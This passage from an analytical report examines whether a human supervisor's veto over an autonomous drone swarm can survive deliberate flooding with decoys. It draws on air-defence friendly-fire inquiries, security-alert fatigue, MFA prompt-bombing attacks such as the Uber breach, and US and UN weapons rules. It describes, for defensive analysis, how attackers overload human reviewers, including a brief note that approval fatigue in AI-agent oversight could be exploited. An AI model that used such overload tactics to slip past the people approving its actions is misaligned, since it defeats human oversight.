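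- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and so had a poor picture of other air traffic.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

The inquiry also criticised the flight routes and the instructions to aircrew. It did not list the number of targets or tasks as a cause. The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles, but nothing in the summary suggests that other work kept them from examining this object. They followed the rules but misidentified it with the means available to them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation also found that the crew had fired in what they perceived as self-defence.

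A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry expected the computer to reclassify the aircraft once its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped by bringing new evidence rather than by giving the crew more time to think. This is an argument for having drones in a swarm hold fire by default when the operator does not respond, since a drone that circles for another minute may see its target from a different side.

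The British summary lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributing factor. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, and the crew launched the missile themselves.

In the second loss, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a Patriot killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a false track, a radar record of an object that did not exist, which probably came from electromagnetic interference. Officers ordered the battery to ready its launchers, but it was in automatic firing mode, so the order released the missiles. If this account is right, the case resembles a failed veto more than the Tornado does, because the battery fired without anyone deciding that it should. But the problem was confusion about the firing mode, and the crew saw a single false missile rather than a flood of them.

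### A system built for saturation that never came

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The board noted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but Iraq's attacks were not heavy. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same airspace.

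So many friendly aircraft were flying that even a tiny error rate was enough to cause deaths. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, though the rate must have been higher among aircraft that came within a Patriot's range. Yet because real targets were so rare, those two errors made up 18 percent of everything US batteries fired at. For the same reason, a swarm that searches a busy road for a handful of tanks can misidentify very few of the vehicles it sees and still aim a large share of its attacks at the wrong ones, even when nobody has set out a decoy.

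The board recommended more operator oversight and control. It also expected later wars to be more demanding, with missiles and aircraft attacking together. These views conflict because more oversight takes more time, and operators would have little time during a mass attack.

Hawley studied how the crews had come to trust the system so much. A general had asked for the study because he was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. Tests before the war had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and operators' training did not cover it. Units relied on rote drills and often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own inquiry judged Patriot "too lethal" for crews with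 so little training. According to a July 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded officers' skills in following other air traffic.

Hawley concludes that these conditions made the crews prone to automation bias, which also appeared in the flight-simulator experiments. He warns against blaming the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. His account explains how the organisation created these conditions but does not reconstruct the crews' thinking second by second, so the bias is an inference. The crew that fired on the Tornado had little reason to disbelieve the computer, and a more sceptical crew might also have fired.

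Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied 28 air defence systems and argue that automation has made human control effectively meaningless in some targeting decisions. They give two reasons. The systems are too fast and complex for operators to deliberate, and armies have gradually handed over tasks until little is left for the human. The Patriot cases fit the second reason better than the first. On the public evidence, the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to judge one object. Their control was weak because they had so little to check the computer against, so a veto can become nominal without saturation.

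### A cruiser under attack in the Red Sea

Investigators came closer to describing an overloaded crew in a more recent case. Late on 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s from the carrier Harry S. Truman. One hit one jet after both crew members had ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind a second jet.

The carrier's group had been fighting Yemen's Houthi movement that night. It had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and more drones were reported in the air, according to TWZ's summary in *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. People on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook at least one of them for an anti-ship missile.

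Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) draws on the Navy's investigation, which found that the cruiser's captain "had low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Distractions on watch contributed, as did an IFF system that had been failing for weeks, a data link that went down for about three hours that evening, an air defence plan that some units never received and too little joint training. Attention clearly mattered, but it is impossible to say how much, because even a rested crew with nothing else to do would have seen jets mislabelled on its screen.

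After the first report of the engagement, and a radio call of "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, the length of nearly ten 30-second veto windows. Officers who suspected a mistake still needed time to work out what was happening and whose job it was to intervene. A swarm's supervisor might need time to do the same before halting the whole swarm.

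### Three American jets over Kuwait

The Iran war began on 28 February 2026. Early on 2 March, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, referred to "Kuwaiti air defenses" in its statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and reported attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time. At first sight, the incident looks like a case of saturation, with a missile crew facing a crowded radar screen.

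Later reporting suggests a different explanation. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. The Journal's three sources knew only the initial findings. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes an apparently genuine video in which the Kuwaiti jet and an F-15E are close enough to appear in the same frame. A former F/A-18 pilot told him that a ground controller might have misdirected the Kuwaiti pilot, but found even that hard to believe. The former pilot thought one accidental launch was possible, but not two, let alone three.

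CENTCOM opened an investigation, but no published findings explain what happened. If the early reports are correct, a fighter pilot made the mistake in daylight and fired the weapons himself. Nothing public shows how many objects he was following, what his radar displayed or what the controllers told him. The drones may have made everyone tense, kept the controllers busy or had nothing to do with the mistake. Pilots have made this kind of mistake before without a mass attack. In 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after a visual check, killing 26 people.

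Another such incident in the war occurred on 4 December, when an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's preliminary explanation was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after several drone and missile threats (Slayton 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation is still under way, so it is too early to count this incident as evidence of overload either.

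### The drone that no one detected

A day before the Kuwaiti incident, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a working seaport in Kuwait, and killed six soldiers. It was the deadliest attack on US troops in the war. Army investigators identified the drone as a jet-powered Shahed, according to ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026).

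Soldiers in Kuwait had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. when a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38. They took off their helmets and went back to work, and about 20 minutes later an Iranian drone came through the roof. The Army's report found that no radar "or other defensive measures" had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

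The failure was in the sensors. A larger crew or a longer countdown would not have helped, because operators cannot review an object that never appears on the screen. A swarm's supervisor has the same problem. If an ambulance stands next to a tank and the classifier reports only the tank, the supervisor sees nothing that would prompt a veto.

People had made decisions earlier. Someone gave the all-clear, and commanders had moved the soldiers to the port as part of a plan to spread out American forces. The Army maintains that it made every effort to protect them and that its sites in Kuwait had layered defences. Soldiers had warned that the building was vulnerable to drones, and some of their sworn statements in the report conflict with the Army's conclusion, according to an updated Associated Press story. More than 50 of the report's nearly 400 pages are redacted, and they may include the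 reason for the all-clear. The public text does not mention decoys or an overloaded operator.

### What Patriot crews worry about

Interviews with crews also provide evidence about attention. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators. Each used a set of cards to rank eight problems from the research literature by how much harm they could do to a mission, from 8 for the most harmful to 1 for the least.

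| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the situation | 5.1 |
| Attentional tunnelling (fixing on one thing and neglecting the rest) | 4.8 |
| Losing track of the system's mode | 4.3 |
| Trouble identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
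| Doing two jobs at once | 2.8 |

Attentional tunnelling ranked near the middle, with an average close to the 4.5 that random ranking would give. Some soldiers thought it a serious danger, especially for beginners who get stuck on a confusing piece of data while other tasks pile up. Those who ranked it lower said that repeated exercises with many targets had taught them to cope. That is mildly encouraging for a swarm's supervisor, who could train against simulated floods of targets, though soldiers' confidence after an exercise does not show how well they performed in it.

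The low score for automation bias seems to conflict with Hawley's diagnosis. The soldiers said the Army now stresses the consequences of blind trust so heavily that they would not simply go along with the system. The training may have worked, but people may also be bad at noticing this bias in themselves. The specialists with the most technical knowledge ranked automation bias higher than the others did, but the groups were too small for a proper comparison.

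The top item matters for a veto because a supervisor who does not know which objects the classifier tends to confuse can look at a picture for half a minute and still not know what to look for. Several interviewees said they had learned the system mostly by themselves during deployments.

The ranking doesn't show how important overload is, because none of the eight cards named it. The earlier research that Drzymala and colleagues reviewed listed information overload as a problem, but their cards covered only related problems, such as tunnelling and doing two jobs. Soldiers still described overload in the interviews, saying that identifying tracks becomes difficult when operators must attend to several tracks, system faults and incoming orders at once, and that this can lead to indecision. Even knowledgeable operators could become overloaded if the crew divided the work badly.

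### Why so little of this isolates attention

Investigators would need to know how many objects were on the screen, which ones the crew examined and for how long to establish that the crew had too much to look at. The public accounts of these incidents do not give those numbers. Armies have reasons to keep them secret, since an enemy could use them to work out how large an attack has to be to overwhelm a crew. Inquiries also tend to follow disasters, and nobody publishes comparable studies of crews that handled the same number of objects successfully. Without such studies, it is difficult to say whether a heavy load made the errors more likely.

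Even good data from air defence would have to be applied to attacking swarms with care, because the risks of holding fire are different. A crew that fails to shoot at a real missile may be dead a minute later. A supervisor who vetoes a strike on a real tank loses an opportunity, but the tank may still be there in an hour. This makes automatic fire easier to justify in defence, and some official rules make an exception for it. It also means that a swarm can often wait when nobody responds to its request to strike, which a battery under attack often can't do. A commander who suspects a trick can also pull a swarm back, but a defender can't postpone the next wave.

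The cost ratios also do not apply to swarms of cheap single-use drones. A Gerbera is worth its price because it can draw a missile that costs many times more, whereas a swarm loses far less money on each decoy it hits.

The attacker has less help in identifying what not to hit. The aircraft that Patriot and the Gettysburg hit were supposed to carry transponders, and much of what investigators recommended after the Tornado's loss was about making them work. An ambulance or a family car on a road near the front usually has no device that responds to a drone's query, so if the classifier misidentifies it, the supervisor's judgment may be the only check left.

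## Deliberate flooding of human reviewers in computer security

There is better evidence of intent in computer security than in wartime records, which seldom show whether an attacker meant to overload the people on the other side. Computer attackers have deliberately overloaded people who had to review or approve something. Some hide a real intrusion among false alerts so that analysts find it late or not at all. Others send an account owner repeated login requests until the owner approves one.

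### Burying an intrusion under alerts

Large organisations watch their networks from a security operations centre, where software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious and analysts decide how to respond. Analysts are short of time even when nobody is deliberately flooding them with alerts. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites over 17,000 alerts a week for a typical centre, or about 100 an hour around the clock, more than half of them false. In 2015 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed security staff and found a similar number of malware alerts, of which their teams investigated about 4 percent.

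Many security alerts are duplicates. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a rate of about 14 alerts an hour, of which 52 percent were false and 64 percent were redundant. Duplicate reports of one decoy would likewise waste a swarm supervisor's time unless they were merged.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large centre that linked only about one in every 10,000 daily alerts to a real attack. Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts and relying on the software's severity scores to skim the rest. An intruder can exploit these habits without adding false alerts, by triggering only the kinds of alerts that analysts have learned to skip.

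*Cry Wolf* (2020) describes an experiment on how false alarms affect individual judgment. Fifty-one people each classified 50 alerts as true or false, with no time limit. Half of the alerts were false for one group and 86 percent for the other. The median participant took 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds per alert.

Layman and Roden published the full results in 2023. Precision, the share of alerts labeled as attacks that were real attacks, was 47 percent lower in the group with more false alarms. That group also took 40 percent longer, but the share of real attacks that participants caught did not differ significantly between the groups.

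Precision could have fallen without any decline in people's judgment. Someone who catches 80 percent of real attacks and wrongly flags 20 percent of false alarms has a precision of 80 percent with the first mixture and 39 percent with the second. The slower pace is more relevant to a veto, because it suggests that a flood of false targets could reduce review capacity as well as increase the number of announcements.

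### Distraction on purpose

In 2001 a program called Stick showed how easily an attacker could produce false alerts. It sent harmless traffic that matched the detection rules of Snort, a widely used intrusion detector. Snort's developers added an option in response to ignore traffic outside an established connection, which made each false alert harder to produce.

Most publicly known cases of distraction use a cruder method, an ordinary denial-of-service attack on a company's computers. The flood of traffic burdens staff only indirectly, because they rush to restore the service. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, lists "distraction" among the purposes of such attacks, according to TechRadar's *The DDoS smoke screen*. The council of US bank regulators warned banks about this tactic in 2014, according to *DDoS As a Cover for Data Theft* by the security company Digital Guardian.

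Proof that a particular flood was a diversion is harder to find. Digital Guardian counts the 2011 theft of customer data from Sony as a case of deliberate distraction. Sony was less certain, telling a US congressional committee that fighting the flood might have made the theft harder to detect, but that it might never know whether the people behind the flood were working with the thief. In 2015 hackers stole the details of 2.4 million customers of the British retailer Carphone Warehouse, apparently using a similar flood as cover. *Carphone Warehouse hackers ‘used traffic bombardment smokescreen’* (Dissent, 2015) relays that account from unnamed sources. Neither case shows which alerts the analysts would have examined without the flood.

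### Login requests that wear people down

The evidence on login requests is much better. Many organisations protect accounts with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often just a tap on "approve" on the owner's phone. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these approval requests repeatedly, which is known as MFA fatigue or prompt bombing. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that attackers can generate hundreds of prompts in a short time. The owner may approve one by accident, to make them stop, or because they believe it is genuine.

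In September 2022 an attacker used this method against the ride-hailing company Uber. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's password. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The attacker could not get in until the contractor accepted one, but then reached other employees' accounts and several internal systems.

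Uber attributed the attack to people linked to Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, examined Lapsus$ and similar groups. CSRB (2023) found that the attackers sometimes sent prompts late at night, and in a few cases posed as help desk staff and urged employees to approve them.

Prompt bombing is common. Microsoft counted about 6,000 attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023, according to IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024). Verizon's 2025 data breach report found it in 14 percent of incidents involving social engineering (the manipulation of people), according to DomainTools.

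Attackers who succeed rarely need to send many login requests. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analyses 15,000 such attacks recorded between June 2023 and May 2024, of which users accepted 5 percent. Most of those who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. The attackers seem to have relied more on good timing than on wearing users down. In the United States, the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m., when many employees log in and expect a request.

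A rough calculation also suggests that repetition might work simply by giving people more opportunities to make a mistake, even if they never tire. Microsoft's Alex Weinert reports in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) that about 1 percent of users accept a simple request on the first try. If every later request had the same chance, five requests would succeed against about 5 percent of users, which happens to match the Cisco figure. But Cisco Talos does not report how many users resisted 20 or more requests, so bombardments of that length could still be effective against the few people who face them.

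### Number matching and request limits

Number matching requires the account owner to type a number from the login screen into the phone before approving a login. When an attacker tries to log in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the owner cannot approve the request by accident, and sending more requests does not help. Weinert reports that in tests with live customers, number matching and extra details about each login "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled". Weinert gives no counts, and Microsoft was promoting its own product, but the result is plausible because the owner can no longer approve a request with a careless tap.

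Microsoft began rolling out number matching to all users of its Authenticator app in May 2023, according to Neowin's *Microsoft begins pushing number matching MFA on Authenticator starting today* (2023). Verizon's later figure shows that prompt bombing continued, but it covers many login systems and does not measure how well number matching works where companies use it. Attackers can also bypass number matching, for example by stealing a session the account owner has already approved or by persuading the owner to reveal the number.

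A weaker version of the idea, in which users compare two codes, works much less well. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) asked 65 people to approve a login only if the code on the login screen matched one on a phone. Each person completed 24 logins, half of them simulated attacks with codes that did not match. Participants approved 97 percent of the genuine logins and 49.6 percent of the attacks, a discrimination of 48 percentage points by the index used for a swarm's supervisor.

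Participants took 8.08 seconds on average whether or not the codes matched. Only 41.5 percent reported always checking the code, so many approvals were probably habitual. The participants were playing a role with accounts created for the study, and they might have been more careful with their own. But comparing codes is far easier than telling a tank from a good decoy, and participants still failed half the time when the software let them skip the check.

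Eight seconds also seems typical for approving an ordinary login. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people at a Californian university, found that approving a request on a phone added nearly eight seconds. That is close to the ten-second review in the queueing examples, but it includes the time spent picking up the phone, and the person may approve the request without examining it.

The evidence for request limits is weaker. Weinert recommends software that changes a user's password after suspicious failed attempts, which stops further requests because the attacker no longer has the right password. Neither Weinert nor Cisco Talos measures the effect of a limit by itself. In the Cisco data, most users who accept a request do so within the first five, so a limit of five would probably prevent few successful attacks and mainly spare users a long series of requests.

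### What silence does

A login request fails if nobody answers it, so the attacker needs the user to approve one by mistake. In the Cisco data, requests expired after 60 seconds, and "No response" was the most common reason for failure. But if a swarm attacks by default, an enemy who wants it to strike decoys only needs to delay the supervisor's veto until the veto window closes.

| What awaits a person | Result of silence | What someone flooding the reviewer needs |
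|---|---|---|
| Login request | The login fails | A mistaken approval |
| Security alert | The suspicious activity usually continues | Enough delay to finish the theft |
| Strike announcement, default hold or abort | No attack | A mistaken approval to waste a drone, or delay to protect a real vehicle |
| Strike announcement, default attack | The attack goes ahead | Delay to waste a drone, or a mistaken veto to protect a real vehicle |

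If 100 account owners each receive one fraudulent request, and 5 approve it, 15 refuse and 80 ignore it, the attacker gets into only five accounts, because ignoring a request has the same effect as refusing it. If a supervisor responded in the same proportions to 100 announcements of attacks on decoys, the swarm would carry out 85 of the attacks, because it proceeds unless the supervisor refuses. A supervisor on duty would probably ignore fewer announcements than an office worker ignores phone prompts, but the low success rate of prompt bombing is still no reason for confidence in a veto.

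Reviewing security alerts is closer to exercising a veto in this respect, because an intruder can usually carry on if the analyst does nothing. The informational denial-of-service model described earlier therefore fits a swarm better than prompt bombing does.

People also choose to move from consent to exception. Many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, ask the user to approve individual actions. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a sensible way to supervise a program when the user can undo its mistakes.

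Attackers could exploit reviewers' overload, but this is a prediction rather than a measured result. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to cause approval fatigue, and Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that attackers may time their actions to coincide with an overload of alerts.

### Where the comparison with a swarm fails

An attacker with one stolen password can send any number of login requests with almost no effort, and a program can produce false alerts by the thousand. Physical decoys are harder to multiply because each one costs money and has to get past the classifier. An enemy who could feed false signals directly into the swarm's sensors or software would avoid some of these limits.

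Hackers can also choose among thousands of victims. A method that works on 5 percent of people is good enough if one account gives access to the others, as it did at Uber. An enemy facing a swarm, however, has to overload a particular supervisor at a particular time, and that person may have trained for it.

Analysts can still limit the damage hours or days after an intrusion, whereas a supervisor cannot undo a drone strike. In the intrusions that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2024, attackers had been inside the network for a median of 11 days before anyone noticed. After the break-in at Uber, the company could lock accounts, reset passwords and shut down internal tools.

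Number matching, the best of the login defences, has no obvious equivalent for targets. It works because the owner must enter a number shown on the login screen, which the owner can't see when an attacker is logging in. A real enemy tank displays no such number, and a decoy maker can copy whatever the supervisor looks for. Software could still make the supervisor examine the picture before the swarm attacks, for example by requiring them to mark the gun barrel. But that would be management by consent rather than veto control, and requiring the same step before a veto would help the enemy by giving the supervisor extra work.

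## Official rules and the dispute over nominal human control

A company can require number matching on every account it runs, but the main public rules on autonomous weapons contain no comparable protection for a supervisor's veto. The Pentagon's policy lists decoys as a possible cause of failure in these weapons, and diplomats at the United Nations have drafted limits on how many attacks such a weapon may carry out. Neither expressly requires that the veto still work when an enemy floods the supervisor with decoys. Lawyers and scholars disagree about whether a veto would count as human control under those conditions.

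### The Pentagon's directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The definition expressly includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack.

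The American categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service points out. A swarm under management by exception is therefore an autonomous weapon, however attentive its supervisor, while a swarm that attacks only targets a person has selected is semi-autonomous.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they can exercise some of that judgment before launch. It does not require a human to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, calls that supposed requirement a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

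The glossary also requires that operator-supervised weapons be designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable levels of damage occur. This comes close to a rule about flooding, because a supervisor overwhelmed by announcements may not be able to step in in time. But the directive does not specify how much damage is unacceptable or how many announcements a supervisor must be able to handle.

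Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the directive's definition of "failure", whose possible causes include decoys, human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming and spoofing. A flood of decoys also involves faulty interaction, but the directive lists the two causes separately.

Its testing rule requires tests to give the department confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Decoys are an obvious countermeasure, but a test team could arguably meet this requirement by showing decoys to the classifier on a range, without ever showing a supervisor the announcements they trigger.

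The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. This amounts to holding by default, but a breach of the time and area limits triggers the hold, not a supervisor's failure to answer an announcement.

### The exception for saturation attacks

The directive treats saturation as a reason to let machines act with less human approval. The Department of Defense's 2012 version allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that the weapons did not select people as targets. In a saturation attack, many missiles or aircraft arrive at once, too fast for anyone to approve each interception. Under the 2023 version, supervised weapons used in this way against equipment do not need the review by senior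 officials that most autonomous weapons must pass.

A swarm that hunts tanks along a road would need the review because it is not defending a base. But the 2023 revision made the boundary less clear. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption now also covers supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles, if they target equipment and not personnel. He thought this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. If an anti-aircraft gun fired on an attacking swarm, the swarm could arguably strike the gun in self-defence, and a decoy gun might draw the same response. It is hard to tell how far the Pentagon would accept this argument, because it has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

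On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

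US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update might compress testing. Testing is where the weakness of an overloaded supervisor should show up. According to his office, Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon had assessed enemy efforts to cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons. He was concerned that such accidents could make the United States lose access to foreign bases. If a flood of decoys led a swarm to destroy an ally's ambulance, that would be an accident of this kind.

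Congress may add its own rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate bill is detailed, the House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the new rules face an uncertain path through the full Congress.

### Limits in the UN drafts

International talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on possible rules from 2024 to 2026. Its working draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A swarm with a human veto fits this description because it can complete all three tasks if nobody responds.

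Under the draft, states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One way to do this is to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". An earlier version, which the British advocacy group Article 36 (2025) quotes, listed the same first three limits but used the vaguer word "scale" for the fourth.

The draft sets no figure for any of these limits and does not say how to count engagements. In the earlier example with two real targets and ten decoys a minute, the swarm carries out seven attacks a minute, and the supervisor has examined only one of them. The most natural reading counts all seven as autonomous, since the software selected every target. A government that wanted more freedom could count only the six unexamined attacks, or argue that none are autonomous because a human supervises the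 swarm. Under that argument, the limit would never apply to the swarm, even while its supervisor was saturated.

Some other provisions would help with a flood, though they don't address one directly. States should run realistic simulations in operational environments and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". They should also ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" destroys or disables itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could rely on a self-destruct timer and never find out whether a supervisor can stop the swarm in time.

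The July 2026 draft kept most of this. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement by the lawyer Bonnie Docherty, praises the draft's paragraph 36 for limiting time, space and number of engagements, and for allowing only a human to change the weapon's targets. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) went further and asked for an explicit ban on systems that "inherently lack meaningful human control". Even that ban might not cover a swarm that an enemy can flood with decoys, because the lack of control is not inherent if the supervisor has good control when there are no decoys.

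The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to their chair in the UN transcript of a later meeting. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from the day before. The two texts described above are therefore not the agreed wording, and several observers thought the final version was weaker. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, reports that the adopted text defines autonomous weapons but weakens control over them. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regrets that the text does not fully reflect the progress made, but considers it a sufficient basis for a treaty.

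Governments also differ over what the report commits them to. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate states for the record that the report's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control". On that view, a supervisor who had fallen behind would not breach the report's terms.

### The review conference of November 2026

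The treaty's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Løvold (2026), who is sympathetic to a treaty, describes the drafting almost hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the United States and Russia gradually cut the text back. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

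The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its content or legal status. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding. *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) cites humanitarian groups' warning that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. The talks have so far produced no binding limit on how many attacks a swarm may carry out, and any future text needs the consent of the governments that weakened this one.

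### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to keep the control measures in paragraph 36 and the requirement to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments". It also proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

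The second rule exists because an object's status can change. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a drone reaches it, whereas a tank remains a military target. The rule would reduce the number of civilian objects that match what the swarm is looking for. It would do little against a flood of decoys, because decoy makers mostly imitate tanks, radars and launchers, which swarms could still attack under the rule.

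The ICRC's general position of 2021 came closer to addressing the supervisor's problem by calling for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". A supervisor who reaches only one announcement in ten is hardly effective, but the ICRC did not say how states should measure effectiveness or whether they should measure it under enemy interference.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UN drafts (December 2025 and July 2026) | ICRC (August 2026) |
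|---|---|---|---|
| Number of engagements | No general limit | Limit without a figure | Keep the limit in the draft |
| Duration and area | As the commander intended | Limits without figures | Keep the limits in the draft |
| Testing | Realistic, against an adapting enemy | Realistic | Realistic and in varied conditions |
| Veto that works during a flood | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

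### Control in name only

In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), the roboticist Noel Sharkey sorts human control of weapons into five levels, from a person who deliberates about each target to a machine that attacks with no human involvement. He considers the second-weakest level, which gives a person a limited time to veto an attack, unacceptable because a short countdown encourages people to go along with the machine and leaves no room for doubt. A veto also reverses the presumption in the laws of war that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, because the attack goes ahead while the supervisor is still unsure.

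Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. This is nearly the same idea as de facto full autonomy.

Bode and Watts reach a similar conclusion about air defence. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that people working inside a fast digital system can exercise moral judgment at all, because they come to see the situation in the machine's terms. Løvold reports that she called the outcome in Geneva a "damp squib" that threatens human control.

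### The case for supervised autonomy

Supporters think humans can exercise control before launch instead of approving each strike. The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that the laws of war require an attacker to take feasible precautions, aim at military objectives and avoid excessive harm to civilians, but do not require a human to decide on each strike. A commander can do much of this before launch by choosing where and when to send a weapon and what it may attack. Schmitt and Thurnher also expect some future combat to move too fast for human operators, so an army that insisted on approving each strike might lose.

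Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz pointed out in 2015 that at least 30 countries already had human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships, bases and vehicles against attacks too fast for people to approve each shot. Slower approval would make sailors on a ship under missile attack more likely to die. Most governments accept these weapons, and few campaigners have tried to eliminate them.

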